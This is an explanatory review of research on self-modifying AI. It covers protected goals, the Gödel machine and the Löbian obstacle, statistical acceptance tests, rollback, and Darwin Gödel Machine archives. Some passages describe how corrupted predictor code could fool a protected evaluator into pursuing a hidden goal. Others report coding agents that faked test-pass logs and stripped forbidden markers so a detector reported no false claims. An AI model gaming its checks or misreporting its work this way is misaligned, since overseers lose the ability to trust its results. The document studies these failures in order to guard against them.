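Contributors to an online forum raised a more general objection to protected goals. One of them had suggested that engineers could perhaps protect part of an AI system the way an operating system protects its kernel, its most protected part. Operating systems give programs different levels of access, and ordinary programs can't easily modify the kernel.

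In reply, a critic described a system whose utility function U is protected but whose code for predicting consequences is not. Someone, or the system itself, adds a second utility function Q to the unprotected code. The code then predicts the real consequences of each action and finds the best one for Q. It gives U predictions of excellent results for that action and poor results for all the others. U scores these predictions correctly and approves the action, so the system pursues Q even though U is unchanged.

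Suppose the protected function U rewards a clean flat and Q rewards a full battery. Cleaning would score 0.8 on U, and staying on the charger would score 0. The altered code falsely predicts that the flat will be spotless if the robot stays on the charger and filthy if it cleans. U scores these predictions 1 and 0.1, so the robot stays on the charger.

In GOLEM, the unprotected code is the predictor, and the fixed tester guards against the crude form of the objection. If the repository contains days when the robot stayed on its charger and the flat got dirtier, a predictor that predicts a spotless flat on such days will do badly in testing. A system with a protected utility function but no tester would lack this defence.

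A subtler predictor could still pass if it were accurate about every program in the record and wrong only about one that has never run. Another contributor to the discussion described the same weakness in a check based on test cases, since a harmful modification could leave the answers to those cases unchanged and alter everything else. More tests would help, but they take time and make the system less flexible.

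An error that consistently favours one hidden goal is less likely to arise by accident than an ordinary mistake like the one about braking. It becomes more plausible if the searcher is intelligent enough to have its own aims, because the searcher writes both the predictors and the programs they assess. It could propose a harmful program together with a predictor that overrates it. The metaprogram would not detect this, because it has no independent information about programs that have not run.

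The operating program chooses its own actions until the metaprogram replaces it. Its goal may produce good behaviour in every situation the predictor considers and bad behaviour elsewhere. The evaluator scores predicted worlds and does not check why a program would bring them about.

The person who proposed the comparison with operating systems accepted the weaker conclusion that protected code might not be sufficient for safety but would probably be a good start. This seems a fair assessment of GOLEM. Protection stops a careless edit from overwriting the evaluator, which is a real danger early on, but it does much less against code that influences the evaluator's inputs.

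### Goals that change gradually

In later work, from 2020, Goertzel considered a system whose goal includes improving that goal. The system should achieve some aim A, create a new goal in the spirit of the old one, and then fulfil the new goal. The new goal contains the same instruction, so this produces a series G, G₁, G₂ and so on. Small errors could build up along the series until the goal had become completely different.

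Goertzel suggests that the series of revised goals may converge, so that late revisions change the goal very little. He compares this to the Koch snowflake, a curve made by repeatedly adding smaller triangles to a triangle. The first few shapes differ noticeably, but by the hundredth, each is very close to the next. His mathematical argument, which he calls highly tentative, treats the limit as an infinite goal that contains itself.

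Convergence would offer little protection against early errors. If the first revision moves the goal by 1 unit and each later revision moves it half as far as the one before, the total movement approaches 2 units, half of it from the first revision. Goertzel similarly knows of no reason to think that a system starting with human-like goals would avoid radical drift, even if one of its distant successors could trust its own goals to stay much the same.

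Shrinking revisions do not guarantee that the goal converges either. If successive revisions measure 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the hundredth is only 0.01 units, but the first hundred can move the goal by about 5.2 units in total, and the sum grows without limit as revisions continue.

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) rejects the main idea behind the fixed GOLEM. He argues that the adaptable parts of an advanced system will often get around the immutable ones, and that the system could ask, bribe or negotiate with others to change the parts it cannot change itself. He also rejects having one AI system guard another's goals, unless the guardian's own motives are right.

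Goertzel proposes replacing these protections with metagoals, which are goals about how the system's other goals may change. A goal-stability metagoal keeps the top-level goals much the same, while a metagoal of moderated evolution lets them change only gradually.

The main mathematical tool for goal stability is the contraction mapping theorem. Let F stand for one round of self-modification, and d(x, y) for the distance between two possible states of the system. F is a contraction if, for some number c below 1,

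d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

for every pair of states. Repeated rounds then lead to a single state that F leaves unchanged, wherever the system starts. With c at 0.8, two versions of the vacuum cleaner that start 10 units apart are at most 8 units apart after one round and about 1 unit apart after ten. An accidental change to the goal would therefore fade. Goertzel applies a version of the theorem to probabilities of states, because nobody can predict exactly how a complex system will change.

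The theorem does not guarantee that the final state is good. If an early mistake in the self-modification process gives F the wrong final state, the system will end up there from any starting point, even if it starts with the right goal.

For moderated evolution, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that an unchanging state exists under weaker conditions but gives no general method for finding it. Approximate versions of the theorem can be used to find a state that would change by less than any chosen amount in one more round. He expects a system using them to need more computing resources and a fairly deep understanding of itself.

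Limiting how fast a goal can change does not limit how far it can eventually move. A goal that moves by at most 1 unit per round can be 100 units away after 100 rounds. The limit does give people time to notice and object, provided they can still intervene. In the most flexible versions, the system may also gradually change how it measures the distance between goals. It could eventually classify a change as small when it would once have classified the same change as large, much as the cleaning robot in the first section weakened its acceptance test.

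Goertzel also suggests combining the two kinds of metagoal, so that a system lets its goals evolve when the change looks manageable and keeps them stable when it is too uncertain. This would suit an early system, which has the most to be uncertain about, if it could recognise its own uncertainty. He describes the proofs as rough sketches that are far from rigorous.

In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel extended the approach from changes that a system chooses to damage that it suffers. He says that a system possesses a goal if its ordinary reasoning, memory and repair processes restore the goal after someone deletes its explicit statement. He argues that a system needs both possession and checks on self-modification, because forgetting and data corruption gradually erode the values of a system that has only the checks, while a single approved change that is too large can destroy the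 values of a system that can only restore them.

When a system is being changed, damaged and repaired at the same time, its drift stays limited as long as repair removes more drift between changes than the next round adds. Suppose each change moves the system 5 units from its goal. If repair then halves the distance, the system is never more than 10 units away. If repair removes only 4 units each time, the system gets 1 unit further away every round, although no single round looks alarming. If the system has not yet recovered from earlier damage, the check should therefore refuse changes it would otherwise allow.

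Goertzel proposes a direct test in which engineers would copy a system into a sandbox, delete the goal's statement or some of the memories that support it, and record whether the goal returns and how fast. The test has not yet been run. He developed the theory with help from Claude and his own AI agents.

A reader of the post pointed out that Goertzel's measure records how far a system has moved from its current goal, but not whether the move was damage or a justified correction. If a system acquired a mistaken goal early and came to possess it in this sense, it would restore the goal after engineers deleted it.

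## Tests that a change must pass before installation

GOLEM installs whichever program its predictor rates highest, and the predictor may be wrong. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), applies a stricter test by requiring a proof that each rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for complex systems, so some recent designs accept statistical evidence from trials instead.

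### How the Gödel machine works

The Gödel machine's first program has two parts. The problem solver deals with the outside world, for example by driving a robot vacuum cleaner. The proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. The new code may replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. The fixed version of GOLEM, by contrast, protects its evaluator and installer from every change.

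The proofs start from axioms, which are statements the machine accepts without proof. Its designers write them into the first program. They describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the machine's own initial code;
- the costs of computing and acting, and the rewards, such as points for dust;
- the environment, as far as the designers know it;
- the rules of arithmetic and probability;
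- the utility function, for example the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

The searcher can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something read from the machine's memory, such as a sensor input. It therefore cannot produce a proof with an invalid step.

Before new code can run, the searcher must prove a statement that Schmidhuber calls the target theorem. If u is the utility function and t is a time in the near future, the theorem states that

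u(switch to the new code at t) > u(keep running the old code at t)

The statement to be proved refers to a particular time t because finding and checking a proof takes a while, and a rewrite that would have helped a minute ago may no longer help. If the proof is ready before t, the machine switches to the new code.

The search gives short proof-generating programs more time than long ones. In a language with four instructions, a program ten instructions long gets about a millionth of the search time. If that program needs one second to produce its proof, the search takes roughly 12 days to find the proof. For a program twice as long with the same running time, the search would take about 35,000 years. The machine may speed up its searcher only after the original searcher has proved that this is worthwhile.

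### Why the test counts further search

The old code in the target theorem includes the proof searcher, so the value of keeping that code includes any better rewrites the searcher may find later. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has an expected score of 60 points if it never changes. It finds a rewrite worth 65 points, but this rewrite deletes the proof searcher to free memory. If the vacuum cleaner keeps searching, it has an even chance of finding a rewrite worth 80 points, and it can install the first rewrite if it doesn't find one. Assuming the search itself loses no points, waiting is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 65, or 72.5 points. A test that compared the 65-point rewrite only with the present cleaning program would accept it, since 65 is more than 60. The Gödel machine rejects that rewrite, since 65 is less than 72.5, and so avoids an early change that would have ended later improvement.

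The same reasoning applies to the new code, whose value includes the effects of every change it will later make. A rewrite that looks good now but leads to a disastrous rewrite next year therefore has low value from the start.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is useful before installing it, and his optimality theorem follows almost directly from this requirement. The theorem states that when the machine rewrites itself, switching to the new code has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. It assumes that designers can express the utility function formally and that the axioms do not contradict each other. Schmidhuber calls the result global optimality, but it means only that the rewrite is better than continuing the current search with the given axioms and resources, so a better rewrite may exist.

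The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be able to prove that doubling the speed of a routine is worth the short time the change takes to install. But it must ignore every improvement it cannot prove to be worthwhile, and Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments it could never prove any.

### Valid proofs from false axioms

A valid proof can still lead to a harmful change if one of the axioms is false. In the stairs example, GOLEM's predictor relied on the false assumption that the edge sensor always stops the robot. If the designers make this assumption an axiom of the Gödel machine, the machine can prove that the fast program is useful and will install it. The optimality theorem still holds despite the false axiom, because it requires only that the axioms be consistent.

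A false axiom can also make the system inconsistent. If the robot falls and survives, its memory holds an observation that contradicts a theorem. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, including the target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these problems. For example, a fall does not contradict an axiom that gives the sensor a 99.9% chance of working.

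A Gödel machine may not be able to correct its axioms. Schmidhuber expects it to replace them with theorems that follow from the old ones, which helps with speed but does not correct errors in the old axioms. The designers therefore fix the most important assumptions at the start, when they know least about how the machine will behave.

Hibbard objects that a proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation, because it depends on arbitrary assumptions about starting probabilities. This seems right for a claim such as "the robot will not fall". The objection is less convincing for a claim about code alone, such as "the new routine returns the same answers as the old one", because proving that depends mainly on knowing how the hardware works.

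### The Löbian obstacle

A system that relies on proofs has difficulty approving a successor that also relies on proofs, even if its axioms are true. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains that a system cannot check everything a smarter successor will do. If it could work out all the successor's actions in advance, the successor would not be smarter. The system therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor's judgement.

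Suppose the vacuum cleaner acts only when it has proved, in a proof system T, that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to install a faster version that follows the same rule. It can verify that the new version will act only on proofs in T. To conclude that the new version's actions will be safe, it must also prove in T that "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe".

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows why a system cannot safely trust all its own proofs. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, if a system proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X. Suppose X is the false statement "driving off the stairs is safe". If the system proves that X is true if it is provable, it will also prove X. The same goes for every other action, so a system that trusts all its own proofs will approve any action.

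The reason is easiest to see when X is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. "If T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T never proves 0 = 1, so it says that T is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

A formal system can often prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. Suppose T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A robot using T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. The tenth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another in this way. Each successor may be faster than the last, but it can prove less. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

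Schmidhuber claims that one proof covers all later self-modifications, and this is true of any rewrite that passes the proof test. But the value of a new proof searcher depends on whether the rewrites it later approves will be good, and the old searcher cannot prove this merely from the fact that both use the same axioms. Some useful rewrites may therefore have no proof. A better routine for steering a robot around furniture may be easier to approve than a new proof searcher, since much of its benefit doesn't depend on future proofs.

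### Partial solutions

Much of the research on this problem concerns tiling agents, which create similar or slightly better versions of themselves that then do the same (LessWrong, *Tiling agents*). "Tiling" refers to this repeating pattern. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the problem in 2013 for a series of agents, each of which must prove that creating the next will achieve a fixed goal.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) also constructs two infinite series of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next. The agents' power to prove things never falls below a level set at the start, which avoids the countdown from T₁₀ to T₀. An agent still cannot have general trust in its own proofs, because that would lead to inconsistency.

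*Paradoxes of rational agency* also describes a simpler restriction, in which the second agent may prove theorems but may not act. The first agent can then use the second's proofs without trusting its decisions. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The vacuum cleaner could improve the routine that searches for proofs, for instance, while a fixed program checked each proof and controlled the wheels. The machine could then never improve the checker.

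Another approach changes the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent uses them to reason about itself. It offers two alternatives that avoid the obstacle and give a defensible model of human-like knowledge and belief. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics, so replacing certainty with probability does not automatically remove them.

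Researchers disagree about how much the obstacle matters in practice. In an online debate, a defender of this research considered an emulated human brain that makes a billion changes to itself. If the risks simply add up, the average risk per change would have to be below one in a hundred billion to keep the total chance of a serious error below 1%. Ordinary human judgement is far less reliable than that, and the defender knew of no way to reach that level except formal proof. Others in such debates expect a capable system to make fewer changes and try each one on a copy first. Their view fits current practice better, but a series of trials still needs a limit on its total risk.

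### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and set such a limit. The designers choose a total error probability, such as 0.05, and each tested edit uses up part of it. For the vacuum cleaner, the procedure would go like this:

1. The system proposes some new cleaning programs and may compare them in quick trials.
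2. It picks one and freezes it, along with the current program, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It reserves a share of the error budget before seeing any results from the test.
4. It runs both programs on the same fresh tasks and compares their scores.
5. It installs the new program only if the evidence is strong enough for the reserved share.
6. It records the share as spent, even if the program fails.

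The tasks must be new because the quick trials favour programs that got lucky. The system must also count failed tests, because otherwise it could keep testing useless programs until one passed by chance.

One version of the test works like a series of bets with a starting stake of 1. After each task, the stake grows by a fifth if only the new program succeeded and shrinks by a fifth if only the old one did. If the new program is no better, the stake has no tendency to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, where α is the reserved share. The stake must reach about 33 for a share of 0.030, which takes 20 wins in a row, and about 3,300 for a share of 0.0003, which takes 45. The system can check the stake after every task and stop testing as soon as it reaches 1/α.

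Wu and colleagues prove, by adding up each test's share of the budget, that the probability of ever installing an edit that fails to improve the score is at most the total budget. The result holds even when later edits depend on earlier ones, as they do in any self-modifying system, as long as each test is valid given what came before. If the score and the tasks also keep the same meaning throughout, the probability that every installed edit is a real improvement is at least 95%.

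The system may not change the test, the scoring rule, the access to test data or the record of spending. These protected parts resemble the fixed parts of GOLEM. The guarantee can fail if an edit changes which tasks the system receives, as it can with the test of Wang and colleagues. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on the same method and adds a correction for such changes, but does not prove that the combined system is safe.

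### Spending a risk budget

In the original version of the method, the k-th tested edit gets the share

αₖ = 0.05 × 6/(π²k²)

The factor 6/π² makes the shares add up to 0.05 however many edits the system tests. The first edit gets about 0.030 and the tenth about 0.0003.

Hoeffding's inequality converts these shares into numbers of tasks. If a program attempts n independent tasks, the probability that its measured success rate exceeds its true rate by at least 0.05 is at most e^(−2n × 0.05²). Setting this bound equal to α gives n = 200 × ln(1/α), so the first edit needs about 700 fresh tasks and the tenth about 1,620.

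This schedule allows the most risk for the first edit, which may affect every later one. A designer who plans to test ten edits can simply reverse the shares:

| Edit | Original share | Fresh tasks | Reversed share | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0304 | 699 | 0.0003 | 1,620 |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 976 | 0.0004 | 1,578 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 1,343 | 0.0008 | 1,416 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 1,620 | 0.0304 | 699 |

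Both schedules take about 13,000 tasks for ten edits. The guarantee of Wu and colleagues covers both, because it requires only that each share be fixed before its test and that the shares add up to no more than the budget. The reversed schedule requires the most evidence at the start, when a system has had the least time to collect it. That may slow early development, but early mistakes could do the most lasting damage.

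The schedule cannot be completely reversed if the number of edits is unlimited, because shares that kept growing would eventually exceed any budget. The designer could instead give each of the first ten edits 0.0003, or 0.003 in total, and start the original schedule at the eleventh edit with the remaining 0.047. The eleventh edit would then get about 0.029.

These task counts apply only to estimating one program's success rate. Comparing two programs with the corresponding limit from Wu and colleagues requires four times as many tasks, or about 2,800 for the first edit and 6,480 for the tenth, because the difference between their scores can range from −1 to 1. About 9,200 tasks for the first edit and 15,200 for the tenth would be enough to have a 90% chance of accepting a program that is truly 5 percentage points better. Other tests may need fewer, but even a few thousand trials would take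 thousands of hours for a robot that needs an hour to clean a flat.

### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues first used a small problem with known answers. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves, and each edit changed how finely it divided those areas. They ran 2,000 series of 40 rounds. When the program accepted edits after only a quick trial, 76.5% of the series included at least one harmful edit. With the Statistical Gödel Machine, none included an edit that failed to improve the program. The final success rate rose only from 75.8% to 77.7%, and the tests needed about nine times as many comparisons.

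A simpler rule, which tested each edit at an error level of 0.05 without an overall budget, also made no mistakes and used slightly fewer comparisons. When Wu and colleagues required more precise estimates of the areas, even the quick trial caused no errors, so careful testing only added work.

In simulations with noisier evidence, the overall budget did reduce errors. Between 0.15% and 0.20% of the series included a useless or harmful edit, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under the simpler rule. But nearly all the avoided errors were edits that made no difference. Where the typical improvement was small, the budget also reduced the number of good edits accepted per series from 1.3 to about 0.3.

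The final experiment trained an image classifier. The system tried lower learning rates, which make smaller adjustments during training, and tested its choice on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The first edit raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, and the system installed it. The second raised accuracy by 0.4 points in development but lowered it by 0.02 points in the test, so the system kept the old version. On a separate set of images, the rejected version was 0.04 points better, so rejecting it lost almost no accuracy. The experiment included only these two decisions, which are far too few to check a 5% error rate.

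In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues stopped counting some of their earlier results as certified improvements, because the statistical limits shown for an image task and a simulated lunar lander did not justify accepting the changes. An acceptance test can therefore fail through ordinary mistakes in applying it, even when the mathematics is sound.

### What a better average can hide

The statistical test limits how often the system installs an edit that brings no improvement, but not how much damage such an edit does. Installing an edit that changes nothing counts as the same error as installing one that wrecks the robot. An edit that improves most results can also pass even if it makes a few much worse.

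*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem for AI agents that edit their own prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. Its rule considers tasks the agent used to fail separately from tasks it used to complete. The rule is called Two-Gate, like the capacity limit of Wang and colleagues, but works differently.

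Suppose the vacuum cleaner fails in 20% of flats, and the rule lets its average score in the other 80% change by up to 0.05. At worst, this lowers its overall average score by 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04. To more than make up for that, the edit must raise the average score in the flats where the vacuum cleaner used to fail by more than 0.04 / 0.2, or 0.2, plus enough to allow for measurement error.

Cai and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gains from successive edits add up with high probability. They also find that the rule cannot approve any edit once the average score reaches a ceiling, even though further progress may still be possible, because the rule always assumes the full permitted loss. If the robot fails in 5% of flats and measurement error is 0.02, the ceiling is 1 − 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.02, or about 0.93. An alternative rule that measures each edit's actual losses can go beyond this ceiling.

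They also construct a case in which the first edit is a real improvement but leaves the agent unable to produce another edit that qualifies. A test of present performance would approve that edit. Wu and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their test, unlike the Gödel machine's target theorem, does not compare the entire future search with what would have happened otherwise. Statistical tests are far easier to carry out, but they can miss an edit that damages the system's ability to improve.

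### Too lax or too strict

Critics of fixed rules for self-modification argue that a lax test lets bad changes through and a strict one keeps the system from ever changing. Some of them would rather rely on a system that understands itself well enough to be careful. Others reply that each change may seem worthwhile to such a system, even though repeatedly making changes at that level of certainty ends in disaster. A risk budget addresses this problem directly because it limits the total risk across the whole series of changes.

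*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For example, a cleaning robot's program could contain a copy of the test and run it on itself. If the robot then stays on its charger when the test accepts the program and cleans perfectly when the test rejects it, either decision is wrong. Hiding the test makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists. Random choices don't solve the problem either, because a test that uses them can't keep its error rate to a third or less on every program.

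The result does not cover tests that consult a person, and it does not rule out tests that make only one kind of error. For example, a test that rejects every change never accepts a bad one. The Gödel machine's test accepts some good changes, but Moser and colleagues show that any test of this kind fails to accept infinitely many others.

A time limit removes the contradiction, because a program that must run the whole test inside itself cannot finish in time. The guarantee then applies only to what the program does within the limit. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can clean all ten test flats but needs just over an hour for each, and the test stops after an hour, so it scores 0. Each edit then makes it fast enough in one flat but unable to clean another. After five edits its score has risen to 5, but it can clean only five of the ten flats. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with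 a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how many safe edits a strict test can reject. The tests classify edits by measured features on which safe and unsafe edits overlap. If the two groups form bell curves one standard deviation apart, a test that accepts only one in a million unsafe edits accepts at most 87 in a million safe ones. A method that could prove half the safe edits safe would accept 500,000 in a million safe edits and no unsafe ones.

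Scrivens suggests a test that accepts an edit only if it keeps a model's parameters close enough to a version known to be safe. On GPT-2, a small language model, the test accepted about 35% of safe edits. The claim that it accepted no unsafe edits relied on estimates of how quickly the model's behaviour can change, and Scrivens could avoid relying on these estimates only for much smaller edits.

His low figure for classifiers assumes that the test never gets better at telling safe edits from unsafe ones. Wu and colleagues prove that a system with a finite budget will eventually stop accepting edits if the evidence for each edit stays within a certain limit. But a test can collect more evidence as it becomes stricter. Under the original schedule above, the millionth edit gets a share of about 3 in 100 trillion, yet the Hoeffding calculation requires only about 6,200 tasks. The number of tasks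 grows slowly because each extra task multiplies the strength of the evidence. A strict test can therefore keep accepting useful changes if the system has a steady supply of representative tasks and the improvements do not become too small to measure.

This answers the dilemma only for changes whose effects show up in trials, and other changes need a different kind of control. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a working system that may edit only listed components, and may edit its own evaluator only when that evaluator's results differ from those of a separate real-world evaluator. The paper acknowledges that these restrictions can block useful changes, but argues that edits to the standard of correctness need different rules from edits to the system's guidance.

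Designers could apply the same principle to early self-modification. They could let a vacuum cleaner change its route planner after a modest trial, since engineers can restore the old one. Changes to its goals, learning rule or acceptance test would require much stronger evidence or human approval. Deciding which group an edit belongs to is difficult, because an edit like Omohundro's example of a speed-up that alters a hidden goal would look like a routine improvement.

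## Trial copies, archives and rollback in systems that have been built

The tests in the previous section are meant to stop a bad change before a system installs it. Designers can also keep the old version and return to it if the new one performs poorly. Schmidhuber built learners that did this in the 1990s, before he proposed the Gödel machine, and some coding agents now keep whole copies of their own software for this purpose.

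### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm lets a learner change itself freely and later removes any change that did not lead to faster reward. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) applies it to learners that have a single lifetime, with no resets between tasks.

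Before changing any settings, the learner saves their current values on a stack, a store that returns the latest entry first. From time to time the algorithm checks the learner's progress and adds a marker to the stack with the time and the total reward so far.

Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ be the times of the markers still on the stack, oldest first. The algorithm removes changes until

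R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(tₙ))/(t − tₙ)

The average reward since each marker must be higher than the average since the marker before it, and the average since the oldest marker must be higher than the lifetime average. If the latest marker fails this test, the algorithm restores the settings saved after it, deletes the marker and tests the previous one.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner collects 100 points in its first 100 hours and then adopts a new route. By hour 200 it has 250 points. It has earned 1.5 points an hour since the change and 1.25 over its lifetime, so the algorithm keeps the new route. The vacuum cleaner then changes its brush speed, and by hour 300 it has 370 points. It has earned 1.2 points an hour since the brush change but 1.35 since the route change, so the algorithm restores the old brush speed. The algorithm keeps the route because 1.35 is more than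 the lifetime average of 1.23.

If the new brush speed had been worse and the robot had only 300 points at hour 300, the algorithm would have undone the route change too, because the average since that change would have been 1 point an hour, no better than the lifetime average. By design, the algorithm evaluates each change by all the results that follow it, because early changes influence which changes the learner makes later. It can therefore remove an early change that works well at first but leads to worse ones.

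In one experiment, a simulated agent had to find increasingly distant goals in a maze. Each success made the agent more likely to reuse the instructions that it had used. After the fifth goal, the agent's settings favoured the shortest solution so strongly that they slowed the search for the sixth. When new rewards came too slowly, the algorithm undid some of these changes, and the search sped up. Over the whole run, the agent needed about 873,000 steps with the algorithm and 1,820,000 without it. At the end, 63 changes were still in force, compared with 996 without the algorithm.

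Another learner could combine simple instructions into its own procedures for changing itself. It made about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 were still in force at the end.

The algorithm judges each change on a single stretch of experience. If a robot is rewarded for collecting dust and the flat gets dustier in spring, any change the robot made in late winter will look like a success. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept this and rely on later checks to remove changes that stop helping.

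The learner that wrote its own procedures could also influence when the next check came, and each check came only after several more rewards. A change that ended all reward would also have ended the checks. The design reduced this danger by keeping the probability of every instruction above a small minimum, which left the learner some chance of earning a reward by accident.

A more serious weakness is that the learner acts on each change before it has any evidence of the effects. Suppose a higher driving speed sends the robot down the stairs and bends a wheel. The algorithm can restore the old speed, but the bent wheel will still make the robot collect dust more slowly than before. The damage also makes earlier changes appear to have slowed reward, so later checks may remove good ones.

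### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A system can avoid much of this danger by trying each change on a copy first. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that works this way. The agent consists of a language model, which stays fixed, and the Python code around it, which changes. The code includes the agent's tools, its instructions and the order in which it does things. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

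Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its code.
4. The new agent attempts coding tasks in a sandbox, ten at first and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

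A new agent does not have to beat its parent to join the archive. This condition for entry is much weaker than the proofs and statistical tests in the previous section, but joining the archive does not deploy an agent outside the sandbox, so the stricter test can wait until someone wants to use the agent.

The agents cannot change the language model or the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. The parent also follows a fixed procedure, written by people, to turn its test logs into a proposal.

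### Why the archive keeps weak agents

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's third edit removes its routine for exploring new rooms. If the system always edits its latest version, every later version is built from the faulty one. If it keeps an archive of earlier versions, it can start a new branch from version 1 or 2.

The rule for choosing parents favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent keeps some chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give the formula for a later system with a similar rule. An agent with score α and n working children gets the weight

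w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where m is the average score of the three best agents. If m is 0.45, an agent that scores 0.50 and has nine children gets a weight of about 0.06. An agent that scores only 0.25 but has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is almost twice as likely to choose it next.

In one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiments, the best agent descended from two versions, created at rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line at round 4.

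The archive lets the system return to an earlier version, but the system relies on test scores to judge when that is worthwhile. If none of the vacuum cleaner's test flats has an unfamiliar room, versions that cannot explore will score as well as the others. The archive also does not remove faults in the first agent's code that no edit happens to repair, or faults in the language model that every version uses.

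### Gains, comparison runs and cost

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in open-source software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

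The full Polyglot result is the more reliable of the two. The first agent did equally well on the 50 tasks and the full set, but the best agent scored 7 points lower on the full set. The search had probably selected an agent that was lucky on the 50 tasks or unusually well suited to them.

Many of the gains came from ordinary engineering. The agents learned to view files by line, replace short pieces of text instead of whole files, and make several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. These changes also helped other language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

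Two comparison runs tested the main parts of the design. In one, the first agent wrote all the edits, so the system never benefited from improvements in its own coding. Its early gains soon tapered off. The other run had no archive and always edited the latest version that could still edit code. It also did worse than the full system, because a poor edit made later improvements harder.

The second comparison shows that being able to return to an earlier version is useful, but it doesn't show that a large archive is better than one good backup. A simpler system could return to its best version so far whenever an edit lowered its score, but neither comparison run did this. The evidence for keeping weak agents comes mainly from the line of agents whose scores fell twice.

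One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred significant fees for using the language model.

### Raising the score without doing the task

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an article by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes cases in which agents cheated. One agent did not run its unit tests but wrote a fake log in which they had passed. The log became part of the text the agent worked from, so the agent later treated its untested changes as tested.

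The researchers then asked the system to reduce such false claims. They added markers to the agent's tool use so that a detection function could tell real use from invented use. Some agents found genuine solutions, but others removed the markers, which their instructions forbade. The detector then reported no false claims for these agents, and one of them got a perfect score.

In GOLEM, a faulty predictor can mislead a protected evaluator. Similarly, the agent here left the scoring function alone but changed the information that reached it. The archive helped people discover the problem because it recorded every change, so they could see where the markers had disappeared. However, Sakana AI describes this case as easy to detect, and a subtler change might have gone unnoticed among 80 versions.

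### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Cai and colleagues constructed a case in which a real improvement leaves an agent unable to improve any further. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores each agent together with all its descendants, a group biologists call a clade.

Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks and its children solve 35% on average, while agent B solves 40% and its children average 48%. A rule that ranks agents by their own scores selects A. A rule that ranks them by their families' scores selects B if there are enough children.

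The system must also decide how far to trust a small family's results. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which reviews several self-improving systems, reports that the system uses Thompson sampling for this. For each family, it draws a success rate at random from the range that the results so far make plausible, then expands the family with the highest draw. A family that has passed 3 of 5 tests has a wider range than one that has passed 60 of 100, so it is sometimes chosen even over a family with a better record.

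The developers also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew each family's true potential could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate this potential from descendants it has already tested. The estimate is least reliable early in a run, when most agents have few or no descendants.

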